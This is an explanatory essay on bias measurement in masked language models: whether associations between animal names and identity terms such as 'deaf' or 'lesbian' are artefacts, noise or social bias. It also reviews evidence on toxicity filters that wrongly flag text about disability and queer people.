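Takeshita and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate small differences in the text, which they call over-amplification. They suspect this because BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT disagree. The best example is an obscenity that BERT lists for 21 of the 45 animals in object sentences and that the other two never list. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by contrast, traces both social biases and accidental correlations in language models to the statistics of the text they learn from.

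To show that a model exaggerates patterns in its training text, one would have to compare its predictions with that text. Disagreement between models isn't enough. If "deaf" followed "dog who is" in 2% of cases and "cat who is" in 1%, a model that gave it probabilities of 6% and 1% would be exaggerating. Takeshita and colleagues didn't count how often the words in their lists followed such phrases. If three models all exaggerated the same small differences, that should make their lists more alike.

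The text alone can't determine the lists. Each model has 225 entries for the 45 animals in human sentences. BERT and DistilBERT share 31 of them for the same animal, and 21 of those are the word "psychic". BERT and RoBERTa share 15, although RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text, and BERT and ALBERT share none.

ALBERT is also harder to compare with the other models because it may have been trained on more than Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Takeshita and colleagues tested its second version, and the developers list additional training data among the changes from the first. BERT and DistilBERT are therefore the fairest comparison. Several things other than exaggeration could explain why those two differ, and why ALBERT differs from both.

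DistilBERT has 65 million parameters and BERT has 334 million. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that smaller models predict hidden words less well, which might explain why DistilBERT and ALBERT grouped the animals less neatly. They tested the models' predictions on 1,000 sentences, using a score for which lower is better. BERT scored 1.062, RoBERTa 1.105, DistilBERT 1.109 and ALBERT 1.113. RoBERTa scored almost the same as DistilBERT but grouped the farm animals about as well as BERT did, so prediction quality can't be the whole explanation. ALBERT also stores only 128 numbers for each token, compared with 1,024 in BERT, which gives it less room to keep similar words apart. This may be one reason why "dreamer" appears for so many animals.

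BERT and DistilBERT use the same tokens, so vocabulary can't explain the differences between them. It could explain some of the ways ALBERT differs from both, because ALBERT has its own vocabulary and ignores capital letters. For example, ALBERT could never list "sarcastic" among its predictions if the word were not a single token in its vocabulary, which is easy to check.

Through distillation, DistilBERT learned to copy the outputs of the smaller BERT. The animal test used the larger BERT, so DistilBERT is not a copy of the model in the comparison. Copying also works best for likely words. A word with a probability of 0.0001 adds little to the penalty during training, so DistilBERT could match the smaller BERT closely overall and still differ on the unlikely words that rank highest by probability ratio.

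A model's predictions depend partly on chance. McMilin cites experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, who trained language models from different random seeds and found that the models relied on links between gender and occupation to very different degrees. Chance should matter even more for the animal sentences, because so few clauses in the training text resemble them that training does little to correct a model's predictions there. Two models can predict ordinary text equally well and still give different predictions for such sentences.

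Chance and lists that stop at five words seem the most likely reasons for much of the disagreement, and the models' size and design probably add to it. The published results can't separate these causes because the models differ from one another in several ways at once.

### Do newer models work the same way?

ModernBERT, released in 2024, also learns by filling in hidden tokens, so the basic account should apply to it. Its developers hid 30% of the tokens instead of BERT's 15%, and trained it on about two trillion tokens of text and code. They also removed the constant vector that makes most of the frequency adjustment in BERT, but kept the single stored number for each token. A ranking by ratio will still favour rare words if that number now makes the adjustment, but may favour them less if the context vector does.

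Masked diffusion language models use the same kind of training to write whole texts. They start with only blanks and fill them in over several rounds. LLaDA, a 2025 model of this type with 8 billion parameters, learned from passages in which from almost none to almost all of the tokens were hidden. The animal sentences have only one blank, so they would work on such a model unchanged.

It is harder to say whether the associations would be stronger. McMilin suspects that models pick up more accidental correlations when their training contains more blanks that can't be determined from context. If so, a model that often sees passages with most of the words missing should pick up more of them. But there is little evidence, and it comes from BART and UL2, two model families trained on a mixture of tasks, which had the weakest links between gender and dates. McMilin warns that these models also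 gave gendered pronouns low probabilities, which makes the comparison unreliable.

Left-to-right models can't read text after the blank, so they would have to complete "___ was a teenager in 1953" without seeing the year. McMilin instead put the whole sentence into a prompt and asked for the missing pronoun. The GPT models, up to a preview of GPT-4 Turbo from early 2024, generally had correlations similar to those of BERT and RoBERTa. A thousandfold difference in size had little effect on the correlations. Training on instructions and human feedback, which most chatbots go through, seemed to have the largest effect.

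In "She is a dog who is ___.", only the full stop follows the blank, so a left-to-right model has almost the same context as BERT. The main difference is that it isn't limited to one token before the full stop, so it can continue with "very friendly", "deaf in one ear" or "hard of hearing". A fair comparison would therefore have to score whole endings, not just the next token.

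## How can an artefact be told apart from a social bias and from random noise?

RoBERTa lists "deaf" for "dog", and the published results fit three explanations. The pair could be an artefact, meaning a stable pattern that comes from the test, the vocabulary or incidental features of the training text. It could be a social bias, meaning a systematic pattern that reflects or reinforces unequal treatment or demeaning views of a group. Or it could be lexical noise, meaning a word choice that disappears when the wording, the random seed or the model changes. Further tests could distinguish these explanations, but hardly anyone has run them on the animal sentences.

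### What makes a correlation spurious?

Researchers often call an unwanted association "spurious", but they mean different things by it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, for example because both depend on something else. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers used the idea and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to hold in new data. Papers also objected that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80) or that a person wouldn't use it (53), and some gave several of these reasons.

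Most of these uses mean "not causal", "not stable" or "not wanted". Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) emphasize stability in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, calling correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data change.

A correlation can be spurious in one sense and not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relationship is stable enough to help predict the tide. In their example of online abuse, a mention of a minority group helps predict abuse because abusive posts often mention such groups. But a filter that relies on this will also block harmless posts containing the word "gay".

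"Deaf" after "dog" is just as mixed. Being a Dalmatian raises a dog's risk of deafness. But if RoBERTa learned the pair from animal shelter notices, the words appear together mainly because new owners need to know when a dog is deaf. In that case, their correlation is mostly spurious in the causal sense.

The correlation may still be stable. Shelters in different towns and years all have a reason to mention deafness, so the pair should keep appearing in their notices. It would probably disappear in reports on greyhound racing. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation can hold in every possible set of data, so anyone who calls one unstable has to specify where it should have held.

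Whether the association is wanted depends on the use. It helps the model recover hidden words, and it could help a search engine for people looking for a pet. But it could cause false alarms in a program that searches news articles for mentions of disabled people.

A correlation that is stable, or even factually accurate, can still reflect social bias. Most nurses are women, but critics can fairly object to an image generator that shows only women when someone asks for a nurse.

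### Does the model treat a control group the same way?

*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) provides the best evidence of how easily something else can be mistaken for bias in a test. It examines StereoSet, in which each item is a sentence with a blank and two words that could fill it. For example, the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be filled with "soft", which fits the stereotype, or "determined", which goes against it. StereoSet's score is how often a model gives the stereotypical word the higher probability, with 50% as the ideal.

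To test how a model responds when the same sentence describes a different group, Pikuliak and colleagues swapped men and women in 250 items, producing sentences such as "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls". In the items about nationality and profession, they replaced the group with ten others chosen at random. They also wrote 142 items in Slovak about the stereotype that men are more competent than women. Each item's score is the log probability of the stereotypical word minus that of the other word, so a positive score means that the model gives the stereotypical word a higher probability.

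The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa and, in the last row, a Slovak model. The last column covers items where the model preferred the stereotype for the original group, and shows how many of them scored even higher for the control group.

| Items | Average score, original group | Average score, control group | Correlation | Stronger for the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 39% |
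| Gender, unsuitable items removed | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Slovak, competence | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 47% |

The high correlations mean a model that prefers "soft" to "determined" for girls usually prefers it almost as strongly for boys. By StereoSet's own measure, RoBERTa favoured the stereotype in 71% of the gender items, but the figure was still 64% after the swap. In the English items, the average control score was between 56% and 79% of the original score. Most of the apparent preference for stereotypes therefore does not depend on the group in the sentence.

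Word frequency partly explains the scores, since the stereotypical word is often the more common one. The scores correlated with the words' relative frequencies in Google Books at 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for nationality and 0.28 for profession. Squaring these correlations shows that frequency accounts for only 8% to 17% of the variation, so other features of the sentences must matter too.

However, the control scores were lower in every row, and Pikuliak and colleagues found the same tendency in versions of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. They conclude that some bias may well be real. If swapping the group had only random effects, the control group should score higher on about half of the items, but all the figures in the last column are below half.

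To isolate the part that depends on the group, they subtract one score from the other:

$$f = \log\frac{p(\text{soft} \mid \text{girls})}{p(\text{determined} \mid \text{girls})} - \log\frac{p(\text{soft} \mid \text{boys})}{p(\text{determined} \mid \text{boys})}$$

For profession, $f$ averages 0.25. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of the stereotypical word are about 28% higher for the stereotyped profession than for a random one. The uncorrected score of 0.57 would give 77%. For the Slovak items, $f$ is so small that it could be due to chance.

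These figures have weaknesses too. A random replacement can share the original group's stereotype (Sudan might replace Ethiopia, for example), which would make the bias look smaller than it is. Estimates of the share of StereoSet items with problems range from 38% to 94%. The wording still affects $f$, and Pikuliak and colleagues noticed that some Slovak results often flipped when they changed the tense.

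The same subtraction would work for "dog" and "cow", with "deaf" and "old" as the two words.

Pikuliak and colleagues also negated stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, another collection, which pairs sentences such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". Negation should weaken or reverse a model's preference for the sentence about women, but on average the preference hardly changed (0.32 before, 0.28 after). RoBERTa seems to respond more to which words appear together than to the sentence's meaning. For animals, one could compare "She is a dog who is ___" with "She is a dog who is not ___". If "deaf" is equally probable in both, the model links "dog" with "deaf" without predicting that dogs are deaf.

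### Can a word be less likely than "windscreen"?

A control can also be a word that couldn't possibly fit the sentence. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested 16 models with between 60 million and 71 billion parameters, including two versions of RoBERTa. They used sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is ___", with ten sex characteristics, and measured the probability of "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term that some Indigenous North Americans use). They then picked 50 random nouns, removed the three that describe people, and used the median probability of the other 47, which include "windscreen" and "courthouse", as the baseline.

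The language model T5-3B consistently put every term except "a man" and "a woman" below the baseline. Mixtral, a much larger model, consistently put "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" below it, and several other models also gave these three terms very low probabilities.

Random noise should put a term above the baseline in some sentences and below it in others, but T5-3B and Mixtral had the same result again and again. This consistency is evidence against noise, even though all the words involved are very unlikely endings and the order of very unlikely words often means little. The sentence also begins with "The person who", so a model that has learned what "genderqueer" means should give it a higher probability than "windscreen". The failure affects words for some groups but not words for men and women, so it is a systematic difference in how well the models handle words for different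 people. That makes it a candidate for social bias, even though nothing in the result resembles a stereotype and no individual prediction is insulting.

Rarity is probably part of the cause. "Courthouse" must be far more common than "genderqueer" in most training text, and Hafner and colleagues didn't correct for this. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the models failed to learn that "genderqueer" describes people, or learned it but still give the word a low probability because it is rare. One could test this by comparing the word's probability after "The person is" and after "The building is". Its overall frequency affects both, so a model that has learned the meaning should give it a much higher probability after "The person is".

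The change rate in the animal test allows a similar comparison. In RoBERTa, "transgender" and "lesbian" become much more likely when the sentence contains "she", "he" or "who", which suggests that RoBERTa has learned that the two terms describe people. "Genderqueer" and "nonbinary" appear in none of the animal lists, but this isn't reassuring, since they may be missing because the models have learned too little about them or because they aren't single tokens.

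Hafner and colleagues also completed sentences such as "The person who is nonbinary has ___" with 40 mental and 70 physical conditions, and compared the probabilities the models gave them with those for "a man". In most models, terms for transgender and gender-diverse people raised the probability of mental conditions more than that of physical ones. For "nonbinary", this happened in the largest model of each of the five families tested. "A woman" had a similar effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mistral's models.

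This is much better evidence of a social bias than anything in the animal lists. The pattern appears in models with different designs and training text, the test has control groups, and the result concerns the people themselves. The main limitation is that Hafner and colleagues used only one wording. The pattern may come partly from articles about how discrimination affects mental health. That would explain how the models learned the pattern, but wouldn't make it safe to use for guessing a patient's diagnosis.

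### Finding bias in shuffled text

Some tests show bias where there can't be any. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) studied GloVe and skip-gram, two methods that turn each word in a corpus into a vector. They measured a word's gender bias by comparing its average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", with its average similarity to eight male ones. In English Wikipedia, common words tended to be more similar to the male words.

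Common words might have leaned male because of what Wikipedia says, so the researchers made five copies of its text with all the words in random order. This kept each word's frequency but removed the associations between words. Common words still leaned male, and the effect was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. This is probably because the vectors also encode how common a word is. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in that corpus and "she" only 3.5 million times, so a common word can resemble "he" just because both are common. A measure based on pointwise mutual information had no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

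This casts some doubt on the GloVe study by Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, which found pleasant words closer to pets and unpleasant words closer to farm animals. Takeshita and colleagues counted "dog" 127,775 times in Wikipedia and "cat" 83,038 times, compared with 25,273 for "pig" and 22,563 for "cow". If the pleasant and unpleasant words also differed in frequency, part of the gap between pets and farm animals could be an artefact, and shuffling the text would show how much.

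*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) describes a milder test, which removes sentences containing "he" until the word falls to a chosen frequency, then retrains the vectors. Most of the text stays intact, so a change in the bias scores is easier to relate to the frequency of that one word.

Nobody appears to have tried either test on a masked model. A BERT trained on fully shuffled text could learn little except how common each word is, so its predictions would hardly change between "She is a horse who is ___" and "It is a horse which is ___". Takeshita and colleagues' method could still produce a list, because it picks the words whose change is unusual compared with the other words, even if all the changes are small.

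A more useful test would be to shuffle only the animal names in the training text, so that a sentence about a dog might become one about a moth, and train a small BERT on the result. The text would still contain "who is deaf", but "deaf" would have no special connection with any one animal. If about a third of the names still had identity terms in their lists, associations with particular animals couldn't be the reason.

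### What happens when researchers train the model again?

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) used five copies of the smaller BERT to measure how much a model's associations depend on its random seed. They gave each copy sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she".

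The correlation between two of the five copies' scores was typically about 0.60, so one copy's scores account for only about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in another's. If the text and design determined a model's bias, all five copies should have had almost the same scores.

The scores also kept changing late in training. Tang and Jiang followed the smaller RoBERTa through the second half of its training, when its overall predictions had largely stopped improving. The standard deviation of a profession's ratio ranged from 21% to 95% of its average. Stopping training a little earlier could have produced a model with noticeably different biases.

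Results for rare professions fluctuated about as much as those for common ones. This weakens the argument that, because the training text contains so few sentences like the animal ones, chance must play an especially large part in their results. The comparison is loose, though, because "___ is a nurse" is an ordinary type of sentence even when the profession is rare, while "She is a horse who is ___" is unusual.

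Tang and Jiang corrected for the prior probability, which they estimated from one sentence with the profession hidden. That estimate varied a lot, and they warn against relying on it too heavily. For the animal sentences, averaging the prior over several wordings should help.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) found that the seed also affects systems built on the model. It used BERT copies with different seeds to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly their answers followed the gender balance of occupations. The averages for the seeds varied around 0.45 with a spread of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if the BERT copy's seed had made no difference. Two of the copies differed by 0.20, which is unlikely to be chance.

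These results make it hard to interpret a difference between two models. "Deaf" is in RoBERTa's list for "dog" but not in BERT's. The cause could be RoBERTa's larger training text, or it could be chance, in which case a second RoBERTa trained the same way might not list the word. Some associations, however, persist through almost any change. All 16 models that Hafner and colleagues tested linked people with male sex characteristics more strongly, on average, with "a man" than with the alternatives, and did the same for female characteristics and "a woman". The link was generally stronger in larger models.

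Associations that RoBERTa acquired by chance during training can still matter to users, because everyone who downloads the released model gets the same copy.

### A sequence of checks

No single check can separate noise, artefacts and social bias. Retraining exposes noise, for example, but an artefact of the sentence frame would appear in every copy. A sensible order starts with checks that need only a free model:

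1. Reword the sentence, for example as "This dog, who is ___, is a she". If "deaf" drops far down the ranking, the result was noise or depended on one phrasing.
2. Change the seed, and then the model. An association that appears in only one of ten retrained copies is noise. One that appears in every copy of RoBERTa but never in BERT may come from RoBERTa's additional text.
3. Swap in control nouns, such as "teacher", "chair" and other animals. If "deaf" is just as likely with those nouns, the frame produced the result.
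4. Correct for the prior by hiding the noun as well, preferably in several wordings.
5. Count how often the two words occur together in the training text, and do the same for the control nouns. If the text contains no such link, look at the vocabulary and the model.
6. Test the reverse direction, from the identity term to the animal.
7. Ask what the association says about the group.

The reverse test has two versions. The first checks whether "deaf" makes "dog" more likely in "She is a ___ who is deaf", which mainly tests the measurement. The second checks whether adding "deaf" to a sentence about a person, as in "The deaf woman is a ___", makes animal names more likely. The second version is more relevant to social bias, because insults usually compare people with animals. Takeshita and colleagues cite the writer Joan Dunayer's argument that calling a woman a "dog" indirectly insults all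 women.

The last question needs human judgement. A model may connect "deaf" with "dog" because shelters write about deaf dogs, in which case the association is about dogs. But if the model predicts animal names for deaf people and not for hearing people, its predictions demean deaf people.

Researchers should also choose the pairs before they run the checks. With 360 pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would show about 18 links in each model even if none existed. If researchers pick the most striking pairs from the published lists and retest them with the same sentences, the results will mostly reflect how the pairs were picked.

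### Three pairs put through the checks

The table applies the sequence to three pairs from Takeshita and colleagues' lists. "Done" means published results give at least a partial answer, "undone" means anyone could run the check with public models or text, and "impossible" means the published data aren't enough.

| Check | Dog and "deaf" (RoBERTa) | Horse and "transgender" (RoBERTa) | Cat and "mute" (BERT) |
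|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| Change the seed | Impossible: Tang and Jiang found only one retrained RoBERTa | Impossible, for the same reason | Undone: retrained copies exist for a smaller BERT |
| Change the model | Done: in one list of four | Done: in one list of four | Done: in one list of four |
| Control nouns | Partly done: also listed for 8 other animals, but not "human" | Partly done: also listed for "cat", but not "human" | Partly done: also listed for 30 other animals, but not "human" |
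| Correct for the prior | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| Count the corpus | Impossible for the exact text, undone for similar text | Impossible for the exact text, undone for similar text | Undone |
| Reverse direction | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| What it says about the group | Impossible: the lists contain no sentences about deaf people | Impossible: no sentences about transgender people | Impossible: no sentences about people who don't speak |

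The comparison with "human" provides very little evidence about any of these pairs. RoBERTa lists "deaf" for 9 of the 45 animals, so a randomly chosen animal's list would lack the word 80% of the time. It would lack "transgender" 96% of the time in RoBERTa and "mute" 31% of the time in BERT. It is therefore unremarkable that each word is missing from the same model's list for "human".

"Dog" and "deaf" is the pair most likely to reflect a real connection in the training text. Its appearance in only one model is weak evidence against this, since only RoBERTa was trained on the wider web. The next step should be to compare "dog" with "cow", "teacher" and "chair" in the same human sentences. If "deaf" is clearly more likely with "dog", counting how often the two words occur together in similar web text could show whether shelter notices are the reason. If they are, the pair would be an artefact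 of which dogs people write about.

The most likely explanation for the link between "horse" and "transgender" is still the sentence frame, with chance partly determining which animals have the word in their top five. There would be good reason to call the link a social bias if "horse" raised the probability of "transgender" much more than control nouns did in several wordings, and if sentences about transgender people also made animal names more likely.

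BERT lists "mute" for most of the animals, so its link with "cat" isn't specific to cats. It is also unlikely that the word appeared by chance separately for each name. The pattern could still be a peculiarity of this copy of BERT, since the version in the 2021 paper didn't list the word.

Control nouns would also help to show whether "mute" is a literal description. If it gains as much with "teacher" as with animal names, the sentence frame is responsible. If it gains more with animal names than with either "teacher" or "chair", BERT probably connects animals with being unable to speak. That connection might still be harmful, because English speakers long used "dumb" both for animals and for people who couldn't speak, and the model could have learned this old comparison. Testing "The mute woman is a ___" could help to detect it.

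## Do these associations harm anyone, and should they be removed?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which the animal associations harmed someone. But programs that filter online comments, some of them built on models like BERT, often treat harmless mentions of disability and sexuality as abuse. Deleting words for these topics from models or their training text could make that problem worse.

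### Why someone might object

Comparing people with animals is an old way to dehumanize them, or treat them as less than human. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as rats, and Rwandan broadcasters called Tutsi people cockroaches during the 1994 genocide. Everyday insults, such as calling a woman a "dog", are a milder form of the same comparison. When a program puts "lesbian" or "deaf" next to an animal's name, it is reasonable to ask whether it has learned this kind of comparison.

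RoBERTa's answers mostly do not fit the idea that it learned to link animals with identity terms from insults. The idea is plausible because "She is a cow" and "He is a pig" are common insults, so a reader could take the test sentence "She is a cow who is ___" as an attack on a woman. If RoBERTa had learned the identity terms from such attacks, they should appear mostly for animals whose names people use as insults. "Dog" fits, since its list includes "lesbian" and "transsexual". But RoBERTa lists no identity terms for "cow", "pig", "chicken" or "sheep", and it lists five for "horse", which is rarely an insult. Its words for "pig" include "selfish", "jealous" and "arrogant", which sound much more like insults than the identity terms do.

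Another objection is that a program might insert identity terms nobody asked for. If a writing tool suggested "transsexual" and "deaf" for a story about a horse, but never "straight" or "hearing", a deaf writer could fairly conclude that the tool treats deafness as a curious detail, like being psychic or a ninja. Takeshita and colleagues argue that demeaning language about animals is wrong in itself, even if the animals never know of it. The argument applies at least as strongly to people, who may well read what the tool suggests.

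### Why the words themselves aren't harmful

"Deaf" and "lesbian" are words many people use to describe themselves, not insults, and a dog can be deaf. A researcher who counts every "lesbian" in a model's output as harmful treats the word as an insult, which demeans lesbians.

Measures based on word lists can easily make this mistake. *FAIRBELIEF* (Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, 2024) used a measure called HONEST, which is the share of a model's answers to prompts such as "The girl dreams of being a ___" that appear in HurtLex, a list of offensive words. The larger BERT averaged 0.045 and DistilBERT 0.017, compared with 0.257 for Vicuna 7B, a chatbot from 2023. A list like this can't distinguish an insult from a description. If it included "lesbian", a model could improve its score by never mentioning lesbians.

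Takeshita and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because the words they single out as harmful come from the object sentences and concern harm to animals. They also write that harmful words appeared in the human sentences, but their only example of a negative trait there is "sarcastic".

Some of the words, such as "mute" and "transsexual", are less neutral, whatever noun comes before them. Even if every word is acceptable, a tool that mentions minorities only in strange sentences still gives a distorted picture of them.

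### Disability in a toxicity filter

The evidence of harm is much better for a program that rates comments. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective API, a Google service that rates from 0 to 1 how toxic a comment is, meaning rude enough to make people leave a discussion. The table shows how its scores changed when a sentence mentioned a disability.

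| Description added | "I am a person" | "I will fight for people" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Tall | 0.03 | not reported |
| Blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

"Tall" is a control showing that adding a description doesn't raise the score by itself. Whether a comment gets hidden depends on the website's cutoff. A site that hid everything scoring above 0.5 would hide both sentences about mental illness, while one that used 0.7 would hide neither.

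The researchers chose these short sentences as examples, and the effect was much smaller in ordinary text. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that American guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, though those for certain disabilities had a stronger effect. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person", raised it by 0.057. The higher scores for the phrases advised against may be partly justified, because people use words like "insane" as insults.

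Hutchinson and colleagues also gave BERT sentences such as "A deaf person is ___" and "My sibling who is deaf is ___". They put each of BERT's ten most likely words into "A person is ___" and used a Google program to rate each result as positive or negative. For most of the disability phrases, BERT produced more negative words than for people described without a disability. This test is more relevant to harm than the animal test, because it starts from a person and uses words that BERT ranks as likely. But it may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers had already found that the program rates some disability phrases negatively. If BERT filled the blank with "blind", the program might have rated "A person is blind" as negative.

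They then looked for a cause in a public collection of online comments made for building toxicity filters. Human raters had marked 4,889 as mentioning mental illness, and 21% of these were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A filter trained on such data can lower its error rate by giving a higher toxicity score to any comment that mentions mental illness.

To find out what else these comments discussed, the researchers compared them with comments that didn't mention mental illness, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments in both groups. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the comments about mental illness. Scores above 1.96 were statistically significant. "Homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2, while "treatment" scored 9.6 and "hospital" 6.3. So people often mention mental illness online while discussing violence, addiction or homelessness,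 even when the comment isn't toxic.

Mentioning mental illness affects how a widely used system handles text about people, and the likely cause is social. The animal lists show no such effect and have no likely social cause. Hutchinson and colleagues didn't prove the cause for mental illness, which would require training a filter on different comments and testing it again. They also couldn't study the words around "deaf" or "blind", because the collection had fewer than 100 comments for each type of disability other than mental illness.

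Their paper describes three ways such scores could hurt people. A website might use them to delete comments automatically, which would affect disabled people more because they are more likely than others to write about disability. Moderators might use the scores to decide which comments to review first, which would delay some writers' posts. A site might also ask writers to reconsider a comment that scores highly, which would imply to a disabled person that a description of their own life is rude.

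### Filters still react to harmless identity terms

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) reports that Perspective handled over 500 million requests a day, for sites including Reddit and *The New York Times*. Google is closing it, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults in five commercial filters, at least one of which used models based on BERT, after sending them more than five million queries. The filters often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to detect hate speech. As a result, they flagged too much text about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, including replies that argued against hate speech. They also missed hateful messages that used coded language instead of naming a group, especially messages against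 LGBTQ people. The paper also cites Heung and colleagues, who found that wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or stop using a platform.

Two smaller studies looked at how queer people write. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two filters on harmless examples of queer slang. A simple filter used to clean the OLMo models' training text marked 7.81% of them as toxic, while HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, marked 31.16%. Dorn (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, found that five language models tended to flag harmless texts by gender-queer authors as harmful.

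Many sites are replacing the older filters with large language models given a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that the targeted groups also use among themselves. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the models reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Slurs are harder to judge than "deaf" or "lesbian", so the models may do better on plain identity terms. Three of the models also gave only a general safety verdict, which the researchers had to convert into a judgement about the slur.

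### Does a fill-in score predict harm?

The evidence that models with worse scores on fill-in tests also behave worse in products is poor, so these easy tests may not be a reliable warning. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, studied 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They compared how much each model's fill-in scores and its behaviour in use varied between the same kinds of groups, such as different religions. One of their fill-in measures was the score of Kurita and colleagues, which corrects for the prior probability.

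If the fill-in test predicted behaviour, the correlations across models would be close to 1. The table shows the correlations for the score of Kurita and colleagues.

| Behaviour in use | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagging comments as toxic | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Wrongly flagging text as hate speech | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| Writing toxic text | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.53 |
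| Writing negative text | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.58 |

Seven of the twelve correlations are negative, so in those cases models with less variation in the fill-in test tended to have more variation in use. The study didn't cover disability, and nobody appears to have made the same comparison for animal names.

Part of the problem is that the two tests often measure different things. A fill-in test with pleasant and unpleasant words may be a poor measure of toxicity. When Cao and colleagues used toxic words in another measure, based on word vectors, its correlation with gender differences in toxic writing rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of that measure's other correlations remained statistically insignificant.

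Research on older word vectors found much the same. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) deliberately increased or reduced the bias in word vectors, then used them to build hundreds of systems that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias in the vectors didn't reliably predict the bias in the finished systems. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison using the same words in both measurements. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech detection, the task that matters more for identity terms. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between a model's internal bias and the bias in its behaviour fell almost to zero ($r^2$ = 0.025)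 when the two were measured on different sentences.

Results for newer models conflict. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures before and after left-to-right models were given instructions, and found that their biases can carry over. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that models can have a strong association that hardly affects their decisions. It tested eight current models on Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In seven of the models, the upper-class surnames significantly raised the estimated chance of an elite education compared with common surnames, by up to 62 percentage points. Yet when the same models rated otherwise identical applicants, the surname hardly mattered. Across the models, the correlation between association and biased decisions was 0.20, although eight models are too few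 for a precise estimate.

The models could still be harmful even if the correlation is weak. If all 19 models flagged comments about deaf people equally often, a fill-in test would have no differences to predict, and the correlation would be zero or undefined. The research is therefore a reason to test each product directly, whatever its fill-in scores.

Training a model to fill in blanks may even help it filter abusive comments. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) considers words such as "gay", which often appear in abusive comments but don't make them abusive. A network without this earlier training can classify most comments correctly by checking for such a word. A masked model has already learned to estimate from the rest of the sentence how likely the word is, so it can get similar information from the context and may depend less on the word itself.

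Chiang proves that the estimate is at least as informative as the word if the model's estimates are perfect and the context fully determines the answer. In a toy experiment where an unreliable clue was right 96% of the time, a network took 857 steps on average to learn the reliable clue with this kind of training, compared with 1,953 without it. Real comments are messier, and HateBERT makes errors on queer slang even though it was trained to fill in blanks.

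### How such words could reach a reader

Most products don't use the part of the model that fills blanks, but a few kinds of tool could. A writing aid might suggest a word for a gap, and a paraphrasing tool might hide a word and replace it with one of the model's predictions. Developers also use blank-filling to create extra training examples, a practice called text augmentation.

How often a tool produced an identity term would depend on how it chose words. The 2021 Japanese paper reported average probabilities for sentences such as "She is a cow who is ___", which few people write. If a tool picked words at random according to those probabilities, RoBERTa would produce "Lesbian", "lesbian" or "Transgender" about once in 2,300 sentences, and BERT would produce "deaf" about once in 106. A tool that always took the most likely word would produce none of them on these averages, because each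 model gave at least one other word a much higher probability.

A paraphrase that replaces "tired" with "deaf" changes the facts, which could be a serious mistake in a news story about a real person. The remedy is to check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, which would also catch errors unrelated to identity.

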